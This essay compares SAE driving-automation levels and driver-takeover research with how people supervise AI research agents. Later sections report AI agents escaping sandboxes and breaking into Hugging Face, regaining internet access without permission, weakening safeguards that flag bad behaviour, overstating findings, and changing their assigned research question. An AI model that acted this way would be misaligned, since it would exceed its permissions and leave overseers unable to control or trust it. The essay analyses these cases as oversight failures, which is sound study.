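| 2: Partial driving automation | Supervised driving | No significant difference |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | Self-driving test vehicle | Alternative |
| 4: High driving automation | Conditional self-driving | SAE |
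| 5: Full driving automation | Driverless | No significant difference |

Participants scored 2.77 on average. The white paper gives the maximum score as five, but the conference version, *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation* by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, gives it as four. Ticking boxes at random would have scored about 2.5 out of five or 2 out of four, so participants did not do well in either case. They did best near the two ends of the automation scale, which led the researchers to propose the labels "driving" and "riding".

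Friendlier names did not reliably help, so renaming the levels may not fix them. The result for Level 4 may reflect the definitions more than the names, because only SAE's definition stated that participants would not be expected to respond to a request to intervene.

The survey recruited participants through notices on university websites, and their average age was about 62, so they did not represent drivers in general. They read a full definition each time and saw SAE's names without the level numbers. The survey therefore cannot show whether the numbers lead people to see the levels as steps in a progression, or how people would behave in a car.

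The conference version appears in proceedings hosted by the University of Iowa, and readers sometimes mistake it for a separate Iowa study. Iowa did survey 2,015 people in 2014, but the University of Iowa (2016) describes that survey as covering what people knew about the technologies in their cars, not level labels.

The market research firm J.D. Power has asked a simpler question for several years. In 2021, it showed people seven descriptions and asked which one fitted a "fully automated self-driving vehicle". Only 37% chose one of the two answers it counted as correct (JD Power, 2021). The sample was 4,000 vehicle owners (Streetsblog, *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech*, 2021). A year later, 65% were wrong, and 56% classed the driver assistance then on sale as full automation (James, 2022). The share of correct answers rose from 43% in 2024 to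 58% in 2026 (JD Power, 2026).

Koopman called the 2021 question nonsense in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021). J.D. Power based its correct answers on Levels 4 and 5, but SAE reserves the word "full" for Level 5, so someone who knew the standard would have rejected one of the "correct" answers. Koopman's criticism goes too far if the aim was to find out whether people can tell driver assistance from a car that needs no driver. The 56% who could not made a dangerous mistake whatever the terminology. But the survey cannot show whether people understand the levels, and the improvement since 2024 may be due more to news about robotaxis than to J3016.

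*Users' Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety*, from the US charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019), reports a much more positive result, based on people's ratings of their own understanding. In its 2018 survey, 3,349 Americans watched a three-minute video about the levels, and 68% then rated their understanding as very good or excellent, but nobody tested whether they were right. The foundation's summary of Level 3 describes a vehicle that does everything "for short periods of time", a limit that SAE's definition does not contain. The foundation's later work (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) still shows respondents a video first, so neither set of results shows what the labels convey on their own.

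In the 2018 answers, people seem to have understood the higher levels as more capable without trusting them more, which complicates the idea that they read a higher number as better. About 60% expected Level 5 to be effective against crashes caused by drowsy driving, compared with 21% for Level 2. But nearly 30% strongly distrusted Level 5 to make crashes less likely, compared with 6% for Level 2.

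Product names can mislead even when the level stays the same. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name*, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone to compare the names of five Level 2 systems. The names could give drivers the wrong idea of how attentive they should be, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Experience may not correct such ideas. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, 90 drivers received training on a Level 2 system and then drove with it. Many differences in their understanding persisted after the drive, and some grew.

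These studies are good evidence of confusion but weak evidence that the levels cause it. A better experiment would show some drivers a level number, others one of Koopman's modes and others a plain statement of their duties, and then observe them in a car. The UK Department for Transport has at least asked more useful questions. Its representative survey of UK adults, reported in *Public understanding of vehicle automation terms* (2026), covered how much attention each feature requires and who is legally responsible.

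### How lawmakers and regulators have avoided the levels

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE's levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government authorises particular features for particular places and circumstances, much as SAE pairs a level with an operational design domain.

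The Act then defines a *user-in-charge* as a person who is in a position to take control of the vehicle. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but must respond to a demand to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge. In both cases, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

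SAE levels would not have told a court whom to hold responsible after a crash, because SAE notes that its roles concern the technical side of operating a vehicle, not the legal side. A user-in-charge would have the same immunity whether using a Level 3 feature or a Level 4 freeway feature.

In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that a driver had to supervise. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that this marketing had broken state law, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the suspension did not go ahead.

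The law on misleading advertising concerns what buyers are likely to believe, so it does not mention levels. Few buyers have read J3016, so "Level 2" in the small print would have done little to correct the impression given by a name like "Full Self-Driving".

California's rules for testing automated vehicles apply to Levels 3 to 5. Koopman argues that this kind of rule creates a loophole, because a company can call a test vehicle Level 2 on the grounds that a human driver is supervising it. SAE rejects that reasoning, since a level depends on the design intent, but a regulator still has to find out what that intent is.

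UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive in a single lane or, since an amendment, change lanes and travel at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The regulation specifies what the system must do, and Koopman credits it for not mentioning SAE's levels. For example, if the driver ignores a demand to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a stop. J3016 does not require such a stop at Level 3, so a Level 3 system could fail the regulation. A separate UN regulation, number 171, covers assistance systems whose drivers remain responsible throughout.

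UN negotiators also drafted a broader regulation, intended for adoption in 2026, for systems that perform the whole dynamic driving task. It would require the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an SAE level cannot replace that evidence.

### "Research intern" and "Level 4 researcher"

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. The phrase is easier to understand than a numbered level, and it correctly suggests that the system would be supervised, in Koopman's terms, with someone more senior choosing the project and taking responsibility for the result.

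The phrase is a less reliable guide to how that supervision works. A human intern does one or two projects at a time and asks for help when confused, so a supervisor can read everything the intern writes. A company could run ten thousand copies of an automated intern overnight, and nobody could read all of their work by morning, but the label would still suggest close supervision. Job titles also form a career ladder, from intern to researcher to head of research, which encourages the same assumption of steady progress that Stayton and Stilgoe criticise in the SAE levels.

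The label "Level 4 researcher" is ambiguous because a Level 4 system needs a supervisor on Epoch AI's scale but not on a scale like SAE's. An employer who confused the two might remove the only person checking the results. "Fully automated researcher" would not be an acceptable paraphrase on either scale.

A company could avoid both problems by describing people's duties and the research domain before giving any label: "This system tunes models on up to 1,000 chips when an automatic test can score the results. It stops failed runs by itself, and nobody needs to be on call. A named research lead chooses the goal and decides whether to use the result." Engineers could add a level number for convenience, as long as they named the scale.

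## Whether a person can be relied on to take over

A company that tells its engineers nobody needs to be on call is promising that its system can handle its own failures. A Level 3 system instead relies on a fallback-ready user, who may be reading or answering email when something goes wrong. SAE International defines that user as able to respond, but an actual user may have fallen asleep. Researchers have tested how well drivers take over from automated cars, but for people in charge of AI research agents, the evidence is a handful of company figures and one serious incident.

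### Monitoring and receptivity

SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity by whether the person has to look for trouble, as the comparison with a fire alarm suggests. The driver of a car with adaptive cruise control must check both the road and the cruise control rather than wait for an alert. The driver can still glance away, as drivers have always done to tune the radio. A receptive person only has to be able to "reliably and appropriately focus his/her attention in response to a stimulus". Noticing that the trailer hitch has fallen off counts as receptivity.

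The distinction is clear for a loud alarm but less clear for a faint symptom. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left whenever it slows. At Level 2, the driver notices the drift and corrects it. At Level 4, the system recognises the drift, corrects it and drives in a restricted mode until it can stop safely. SAE gives no Level 3 version of this example. At Level 3, the system monitors its own driving, but SAE assumes that the person will notice vehicle faults that affect the driving. A burst tyre is hard to miss, but someone who is reading could easily miss a slight pull under braking.

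SAE's definition of a fallback-ready user includes the word "reliably", so a person who sleeps through an alert does not meet it. Experiments can show how often ordinary people in the driver's seat meet the definition, but they cannot refute it.

### What happens if nobody responds

In his 2018 lecture *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what? Automated driving for whom?"), Toshiyuki Inagaki (稲垣) imagines a car announcing that it will switch off its automation in ten seconds. In that time, the car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h. Within those ten seconds, a person who was neither steering nor watching the road must understand the situation and take control.

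Inagaki's main question is what the car does if the person fails to take over. He and Thomas Sheridan interpreted the 2016 edition of J3016 as saying that a Level 3 system switches off an appropriate time after its request, whether or not anyone has responded. If nobody has, neither a person nor a machine controls the moving car. They compared this design with three others derived from Sheridan's scale for undersea machines, which long predates SAE's levels.

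The comparison uses expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit if the driver does, *b* the benefit if the automation performs the fallback instead, and *c* the harm from a car that nobody controls. SAE's design, as Inagaki and Sheridan read it, is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. A design that keeps driving until it confirms that the driver has taken over, and otherwise tries to bring the car to a safe stop, is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*).

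The table compares the four designs using invented values. A successful takeover earns 10 points, a fallback by the automation earns 8, and a car left without control loses 100. In the three designs that give the driver time, 95% of drivers take over. In the design with a right of refusal, another 2% refuse. In the design that switches off at once, only 70% of drivers respond, and their hurried takeovers earn 6 points.

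| What the car tells the driver | What happens if the driver stays silent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take over now, the automation is switching off | Nobody controls the car | −25.8 |
| Take over within the time limit | Nobody controls the car | 4.5 |
| Take over or refuse within the time limit | Nobody controls the car, but a refusal makes the automation seek a safe stop | 6.7 |
| Take over, and the automation will stay on until you do | The automation seeks a safe stop | 9.9 |

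Inagaki and Sheridan reach the same order without choosing particular numbers. Even if only one driver in a thousand failed to take over when asked, they argue, the car that stays in control would be the better design, provided the automation can still do something more useful than switching off. The argument is weaker when the failure that prompted the request has also disabled the automation, because then *b* is not available.

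According to Inagaki, the design that did best in the comparison doesn't fit the 2016 levels. At Level 3 the person performs the fallback, whereas in this design the automation performs it whenever the person does not. The design doesn't fit Level 4 either, because the driver is still expected to take over, and Level 4 doesn't rely on the driver to respond. It does fit Level 4 in the first edition of J3016, from 2014. That level was then called "high automation", and its system alerted the driver several seconds ahead and made the car safe if the driver did nothing.

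Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that SAE either insert the 2014 version of high automation between the present Levels 3 and 4, or redefine Level 3 so that the automation performs the fallback if the driver fails to respond. Inagaki concludes that without one of these changes, engineers should not pursue Level 3 as a goal.

SAE International's levels do not cover what happens when a driver fails to respond to a request to take over. The car may stop in its path, but SAE attributes that stop to the vehicle's failure mitigation strategy, not to the automated driving system. The strategy can also act if a catastrophic failure disables the automated system altogether, which is the case where Inagaki and Sheridan's preferred design helps least.

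This keeps the levels consistent. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when the road has a clear shoulder, so the gap between Levels 3 and 4 is smaller than Inagaki and Sheridan suggest. But it makes no difference to the passenger which component stops the car. SAE does not require a failure mitigation strategy at Level 3, so one Level 3 car may stop when its driver has fainted and another may not. With Inagaki and Sheridan's second remedy, people could at least tell from the label whether a car would stop.

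### Watching the driver

SAE International expects driver monitoring, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is fit to take over, to be useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, as a safeguard against misuse. Inagaki doubts that it can do enough. At Level 2, where the driver is looking is important evidence, but it cannot show whether the driver's mind has wandered. At Level 3, the driver has no duty to look at the road, so looking away is not a sign of misuse.

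Suppose the camera does show that the driver is in no state to take over just as the car needs to hand over. Inagaki sees three options:

1. The car issues the request anyway and treats the consequences as the driver's responsibility.
2. The car handles the problem itself, which makes it Level 4 in the 2016 scheme.
3. The car issues the request and handles the problem if the driver doesn't, which was Level 4 in the 2014 scheme.

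The first option leaves a known danger in place, and a car that could always manage the second would hardly need a fallback-ready user.

Braking gently while issuing the request gives the driver more time. Inagaki and Sheridan found that this helps the designs that switch off after a time limit, but does not always help the design that stays in control. In that design, braking makes it more likely that the driver, rather than the automation, performs the fallback, which is an improvement only if the driver is better in an emergency (*a* > *b*).

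Professionals also struggle with sudden handovers. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected at high altitude when the airspeed readings became inconsistent. The pilots handled the aircraft badly, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Inagaki notes that a pilot on international routes may fly 800 to 900 hours a year but only about three of them by hand. Flying became safer as automation spread, with accidents that destroyed the aircraft falling from more than 40 per million take-offs in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. But Inagaki argues that a safer system can still leave people poorly prepared for the few minutes when they have to take over, and most motorists have far less training than an airline pilot.

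### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers in experiments typically respond in well under Inagaki's ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the alert was a sound or a vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device.

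An average takeover time of a few seconds is reassuring only if the slowest responses don't take much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without another task to do, and to resume control when the car asked. There was no emergency, and drivers could take as long as they liked. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would have travelled about 60 and 800 metres respectively. Drivers who had another task were slower and varied more. These times are a good guide to the planned handover at the end of a motorway section, but not to emergencies, because the lack of urgency probably lengthened them.

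Touching the wheel is also a low standard for having taken over. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator and found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds. With the shorter warning, drivers decided and reacted sooner but generally did so worse, so a quick response may be a sign that the driver was rushed.

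Most of these drivers knew they were in an experiment and would probably be asked to take over. A commuter who has gone months without such a request may be less prepared. The studies support the view that most people can take over within ten seconds of a clear alert, but they don't justify relying on everyone to do so, or on anyone to drive well immediately afterwards. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument requires only that people occasionally fail.

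### What became of Level 3 cars

The Level 3 features sold in Europe had safeguards that the bare version of Level 3 lacks, so they did not test the version Inagaki criticised. In ordinary handovers, the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond and requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver does not. In effect, regulators adopted his second remedy without changing SAE's definition. The features also had narrow domains. Mercedes-Benz's worked only on motorways, at first at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h in Germany. At 95 km/h, a car travels 264 metres during a ten-second handover.

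Mercedes-Benz and BMW have dropped Level 3 for now, perhaps because an expensive feature that works on few roads is hard to sell. Their decision therefore doesn't prove that drivers failed to take over, but the industry's two main alternatives, "Level 2+" cars and robotaxis, both avoid relying on a fallback-ready user.

### How much time people have for each agent

A researcher who delegates work to an AI agent has more time to take over than a driver does, but may have many more systems to supervise. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it only reflects the help agents needed when they succeeded.

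The level this implies depends on who started each intervention. If an agent reported that it was stuck and a researcher then helped, the arrangement resembles Level 3. If a researcher was reading the agent's work and noticed a mistake, it resembles Level 2. A researcher may also have intervened after a change of mind, like a passenger naming a new destination, which would not affect the level.

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday limits how closely people can watch agents. A person who spent an entire eight-hour day checking agents would have about 2.6 hours for each agent-workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, published on 18 November, of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The two ratios may not be directly comparable, because the first divides by hours of human work and the second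 by number of researchers, but the amount of agent work per person is clearly rising.

| Time people spend checking | Time per agent-day at 3.1 | Time per agent-day at 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight hours | 2.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Two hours | 39 minutes | 21 minutes |

Two hours is an arbitrary figure, but it is probably closer to the truth than eight, because OpenAI's researchers also choose priorities, design experiments and do the work agents can't. The table could make the problem look too small or too large. An agent can write more in a day than a person can, which leaves more to check. But an agent may spend much of its day waiting for an experiment to finish, and a person can check some work by running a test.

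A researcher may also have to help several agents at once. The Rundown AI reported that more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, averaged over the period. Suppose each of four agents has a half-day task and an independent 50% chance of needing help. The chance that at least one will need it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and on average two will. SAE's fallback-ready user looks after one car and would not be expected to take over two at once. An agent's task can usually wait, which is the best reason to think that research can tolerate a higher ratio of agents to people than driving could of cars to people.

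The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the agents may not have improved as much. OpenAI had also updated its method. Even in October, about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks failed or needed a person.

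Averages of this kind combine tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. A person could reasonably plan to be interrupted by an agent writing that code. Monitoring is more difficult to plan for because the agent is partly responsible for alerting the person, who may not find out when it fails. Some of the remaining 21% of monitoring cases will have been ones in which the monitoring worked with a person's help, so the figure is not the rate of missed problems.

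In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team made that trade and its agents kept running as much as before, agent-workdays per person would rise from 5.7 to 9.5. A person who did nothing but check the agents' work would then have 51 minutes for each agent-workday. This suggests that the number of people available to take over could fall as agents become more useful.

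### What would count as a request to intervene

A research agent can issue the equivalent of a request to intervene whenever it can recognise that it is in difficulty. It might report that a training run has become unstable, that it has used up its computing budget, or that two instructions conflict. Inagaki wants a car's display to convey how the machine perceives the situation, why it is acting as it is, what it intends to do and what its limits are. A useful request from a research agent would contain much the same information, along with a record of what the agent has already tried, because the person may be taking over several days of work. Ten seconds would be far too short a time limit, and even an hour might be too short for someone who has to reconstruct why the agent abandoned its first three approaches.

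An agent sometimes messages a person only for approval, which is not a request of this kind. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Claude had already performed the fallback, and if the engineer had gone home, the repair could have waited until morning.

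An agent that doesn't notice its result is wrong won't ask a person to take over. Suppose an agent compares two training methods but accidentally gives one of them more data. The code runs, the chart looks plausible, and the agent reports that the method with more data is better. A receptive researcher gets no request or visible failure to respond to. Someone has to look for the mistake by reading the code or repeating the experiment, which in SAE's terms is monitoring. An agent that needs such checks is at Level 2 for that part of its work, even if it never asks for help. Agents' write-ups can also overstate what they found, which makes a cursory check less likely to catch the mistake.

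On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, and revised fourteen more. It made further fixes later in the month. Many of the proofs had formal versions, which a computer can check line by line. A proof checker flags an invalid step even when nobody suspects one. Most experiments on AI models have no equivalent check, so their errors may last longer than a day.

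OpenAI's success figures have the same limitation. They include only tasks for which OpenAI could find a true outcome and leave out those the classifier was uncertain about. That is a sensible way to measure success, but errors are most likely to go unnoticed in tasks with no clear outcome. A rising success rate is therefore of little help in estimating how often someone should have intervened and did not know it.

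People also tend to excuse behaviour they don't understand. Inagaki illustrates this with a pilot who cannot explain what the autopilot is doing but assumes there must be a reason. A researcher with 21 minutes to check a day of an agent's work might easily assume the same about an odd result, particularly if the agent has been right many times.

### What would count as a minimal risk condition

Stopping a car removes most of the danger because most of it comes from motion. Stopping a research run is often easier, and the main loss is time. For an unstable training run, saving the progress and ending the run is a good equivalent of SAE's stable, stopped condition. An agent that can always do this by itself can reasonably be said to perform its own fallback.

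Stopping an agent that has produced a wrong result may achieve nothing, because other agents may already have built on the result and a manager may have moved computing power to the method it supported. A stable minimal risk condition would also require someone to withdraw the result, trace everything that depended on it and mark those findings as unreliable, as OpenAI had to do with the manuscripts that relied on the sign error. This is only possible if somebody recorded which results depended on which.

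The table applies the same reasoning to four kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | What alerts people | What makes the situation safe | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck | A message from the agent, or a lack of progress | Pause the task and save the work | The agent |
| A training run becomes unstable | Automatic measurements of the run | Save progress and end the run | The agent or an engineer |
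| The agent reports a wrong result | Often nothing | Withdraw the result and whatever relied on it | Whoever finds the error |
| The agent exceeds its permissions | A separate monitor, if it works | End the run, revoke access and isolate the model | A person or a separate system |

In the last case, the agent should not be responsible for the fallback, because the failure is its own conduct. SAE doesn't need such a rule, because a faulty radar doesn't cause a car to evade the people who might stop it.

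### The shutdown of 20 July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of how people found out.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one of the routes that agents had used to gain extra access, and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the tests. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May, and agents regained internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert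 about unusual use of credentials prompted OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day it had connected its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service, which supplied the isolated environments used for training. People performed the fallback, and they did it quickly once they understood what was happening, but that took at least seven weeks from the first sighting. None of the agents had issued anything like a request to intervene. The alert came from a separate security system, much as a driver might learn of a burst tyre from the car's pull rather than from a warning message.

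Inagaki uses the engineer Mica Endsley's three stages of situation awareness: noticing that something is happening, identifying the cause, and predicting what will happen next. In July, before the shutdown, OpenAI's staff noticed the outage and found part of its cause, but they restarted the tests because they did not foresee that agents would regain access within days. Someone was available, qualified and receptive, and took over promptly. The takeover still failed because that person lacked information that colleagues already had, a problem that measuring reaction time would not have revealed.

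Reaching a safe condition also took time. OpenAI restored the container service with tighter restrictions, isolated the model mainly responsible, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls while the rest stayed paused. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

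A partial stop can also move activity elsewhere. On 7 August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Reusing the idle chips was sensible if the danger lay in Astra alone, but it would have left much of the risk in place if the danger had been in the shared systems. A company that claims its research can reach a minimal risk condition would have to specify which runs, models and systems stop.

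People again performed the fallback in September, when OpenAI paused training a second time after its agents had escaped a secure environment the previous weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

The alarms that tell people to take over can also fail. An OpenAI incident report of 20 October described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A working alarm can alert a fallback-ready user who isn't paying attention, but if the alarm has been weakened, the user may not know to take over. Before a company relies on people to take over from research agents, it should make sure that the agents cannot alter the system that alerts them.

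## Whether the task and domain of an AI researcher can be specified

A research agent can request help at the limits of its domain only if someone has specified those limits and the agent's task within them. SAE's committee started with driving, which millions of people already did in much the same way. AI researchers share no such task, since some spend a year choosing a problem and others spend it making someone else's idea run faster.

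### Leaving the question to people

SAE International's definition of the dynamic driving task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so those decisions do not affect the level of driving automation.

Research divides into similar layers. Anthropic says its employees get more open-ended assignments as they gain experience, and its examples closely match the three layers of driving.

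| Layer | In driving | In AI development | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Steer and brake | Carry out a task that someone else has specified | Fix a broken export button |
| Tactical | Choose a speed, decide whether to overtake | Work out how to reach a goal | Find out why a network slows down under heavy load |
| Strategic | Decide whether, when and where to go | Decide which problems deserve work | Decide what the team should build next quarter |

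A research level could cover the first two rows and leave the third to people. A company could then describe an agent that does everything except choose questions, without settling whether a machine can choose them well. Such an agent would not fully automate AI research, and its description should name the person who chooses the questions.

A harder problem is that research questions can change during the work. Traffic rarely changes where a passenger wants to go, but a failed experiment often gives a researcher good reason to ask a different question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to design a detector that warns when a model meets data unlike its training data. After its early attempts failed, the agent argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about that instead. A taxi would make a similar substitution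 if it couldn't find the airport and took its passenger somewhere else. A level of research automation should therefore specify who may change the question. For example, the agent might propose a change and a named person might decide whether to accept it.

Anthropic tested its models' tactical decisions on the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work done before the detour. In November 2025, suggestions from Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, beat the researchers' choices 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had raised this to 64%.

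These percentages do not show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices as a baseline for comparing models over time. This is reasonable because every model faced the same 129 moments, although each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way.

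In Anthropic's second set of moments, the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. If *f* is the share of decisions in which researchers go wrong, Mythos Preview would make the better choice in roughly 0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*) of all decisions. This exceeds one half only if researchers go wrong more than 68% of the time. The estimate ignores decisions that are neither detours nor especially good, but it suggests that the model was more useful as a second opinion on a stalled project than as a replacement for the researcher.

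All these decisions concerned problems that people had already chosen. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, question whether agents need "research taste". If taste means only picking directions that turn out to work, they argue, trying a diverse set of directions might do as well. This is plausible when experiments take few resources and a score quickly separates good ideas from bad ones. It is much less plausible for deciding what a company should study for the next year, because the company can't try dozens of year-long research plans and keep the best one.

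### How engineers write down a driving domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives engineers a standard way to describe an automated vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. It sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions and the requirements for defining a domain in those terms. It is mainly for Levels 3 and 4, because a Level 5 system has no limited domain to describe.

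An operational design domain includes static conditions, such as road layout, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and other traffic. Under scenery, ISO separates zones from the drivable area, then divides the drivable area by type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. An engineer who works through these categories has to consider conditions that a short description would probably omit. For example, "urban roads in good weather" does not specify whether the vehicle can handle gravel or a road without kerbs.

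ISO also distinguishes the operational design domain from the *target operational domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle will actually run. If a rainy city wants to buy a shuttle designed for dry roads, comparing the two domains should reveal the problem before the shuttle carries passengers.

Once the vehicle is running, it has to monitor the conditions itself, so each condition must correspond to something it can measure. A map and a position signal can show the end of a freeway well in advance, and the vehicle can estimate how clearly its cameras detect the lane markings. "Heavy rain" is not much use as a limit until engineers choose a threshold. The vehicle can also reach a limit without warning. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 traffic jam feature comes upon a crash scene, which it can't handle, and issues a request to intervene so that a person can drive around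 the crash.

A research domain needs measurable limits, such as "models of up to four billion parameters". Software can check this limit by counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. "Routine improvements to AI" is not a usable limit because two researchers could easily disagree about whether an improvement was routine.

### Six variables for a research domain

Six variables would cover most of what a research manager needs to know about where an agent can work.

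| Variable | Example of a limit | How an agent could detect the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subfield | Training methods for text classifiers | With difficulty, since subjects overlap |
| Model scale | Up to four billion parameters | Count the parameters |
| Computing budget | 3,000 hours of chip time | Read a meter |
| Trust in the success measure | A score on hidden test answers, with checks for cheating | With difficulty, since a high score can be misleading |
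| Permitted data and tools | Listed datasets and no internet | Check a list of permissions |
| Length of project | One experiment, or six days | Follow a plan and a clock |

An agent that can measure its limits may still not work sensibly within them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could check their time and spending at any moment. Yet both main runs ended with less than half of the AI model budget spent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. In a repeat of one experiment, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and could do no more work in the nearly 100 hours that remained.

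A specification should state the length of a project by stage as well as by time. Hours alone are a poor guide, because an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. SAE International distinguishes features that perform a single manoeuvre, such as parallel parking, from those that handle part of a trip and those that handle all of it. A research agent might likewise run one experiment, take over after people have designed the study, or do everything from the initial question to the finished paper.

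Driving has no real counterpart to the problem of whether a success measure can be trusted, because anyone can see whether a taxi has reached the right address. Researchers often disagree about whether an experiment has answered a question. The most trustworthy measure is a computer-checked proof, followed roughly by software tests, a score against hidden answers, and expert opinion. An agent can score well on a weak measure while doing badly at what the measure was meant to assess, and it will get no signal that it has left its domain.

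### Results inside tight bounds

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

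Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold result is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison with people also covers at most eight hours, and an engineer with a month might do much better. The comparison between models is more informative because both had the same starting code. The later model achieved about 17 times the speed-up of the earlier one.

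A fixed task also makes it easier to measure how much AI helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which adapts an existing model to new data. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the work they most wanted AI for, as participants in its earlier study had done.

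Agents can succeed at tightly bounded tasks without inventing much. The company Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on a task that gave them rapid feedback. It found that models differed widely in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled ones already in the research literature.

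Anthropic's project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, described earlier, left the agents more to decide. Wen and colleagues gave them a score called the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (*M* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)
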